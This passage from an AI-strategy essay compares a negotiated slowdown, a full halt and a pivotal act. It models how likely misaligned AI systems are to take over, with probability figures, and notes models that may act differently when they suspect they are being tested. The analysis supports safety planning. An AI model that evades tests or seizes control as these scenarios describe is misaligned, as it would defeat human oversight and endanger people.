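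A deal that breaks down may still have been worthwhile, but Tom Davidson worried that unused chips would pile up and make the collapse more dangerous. Suppose the deal lasts five years beyond the original lead. With a ten-year hardening time, the chance that no misaligned system ever wins rises from 15% to 32%. But if the stored chips then allow six attempts a year instead of two, that chance falls to 3%, far worse than with no deal. With a two-year hardening time, it would still be 93% even at six attempts a year. A long slowdown therefore needs either fast hardening or a way to keep the chips out of use after a collapse.

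It also needs alignment to be neither too easy nor too hard. If alignment is easy, the delay is unnecessary, and if it takes longer than the deal lasts, the delay is too short. Supporters of a full shutdown would wait as long as it takes, but Plan A argues that such an agreement would be unstable because it gives its members too little in return. Another objection is that China may refuse a deal that keeps it behind, and the United States may refuse one that lets China catch up.

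Barnett and Scher list the assumptions behind their preference for a halt. The most important are that states can agree on one and that someone can enforce it. They also assume that alignment is hard and that defensive technology will often be insufficient, especially against biological weapons. A reader who rejects the last two has much less reason to support a halt. Carlsmith gives a reason to start practicing restraint early, even under uncertainty. Governments and companies would learn how to coordinate and would build some of the necessary infrastructure.

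These options can support one another. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes plans that fail if any one of their conditions fails. If a plan depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is only 43%. With two independent plans that each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%. The strategies here are not fully independent, because one undetected flaw in alignment could ruin several of them.

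### Signs that should change a reader's mind

Evidence that defenses would be inadequate favors a pivotal act only if people also have good reason to trust a very powerful AI. Otherwise, it favors a halt.

These developments would favor gradual strengthening:

- In staged contests, defenders with many chips and AI that is six months old hold off attackers with few chips and the newest AI. This would lower v₀ and answer Tyre's question about the drones.
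- Organizations install security fixes faster each year even though AI keeps finding more flaws, which would shorten H.
- Reviewers with AI help catch most of the errors that testers deliberately plant in safety assessments, which would raise b.
- Several developers apply one another's alignment methods and get good results even where the models show no sign of suspecting a test, which would lower m.

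These would favor a halt:

- The same serious flaw appears in several companies' models after all of them have passed their tests.
- AI capability doubles faster each time while safety reviews take as long as before.
- A cheap attack with catastrophic potential still has no defense a year after its discovery.

If a small team matched the leading models with a thousandth of their computing power, that would count against gradual strengthening and against any halt that relies mainly on controlling chips. Governments would then have to quickly restrict research as well.

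The case for a pivotal act depends on an unusual combination of conditions. Outside investigators would have to correctly predict, over several generations of models, the behavior of much stronger models in unfamiliar situations. During the same period, defenses would have to keep losing ground and serious attempts at an international agreement would have to fail. The developer would also need a lead long enough to finish the act.
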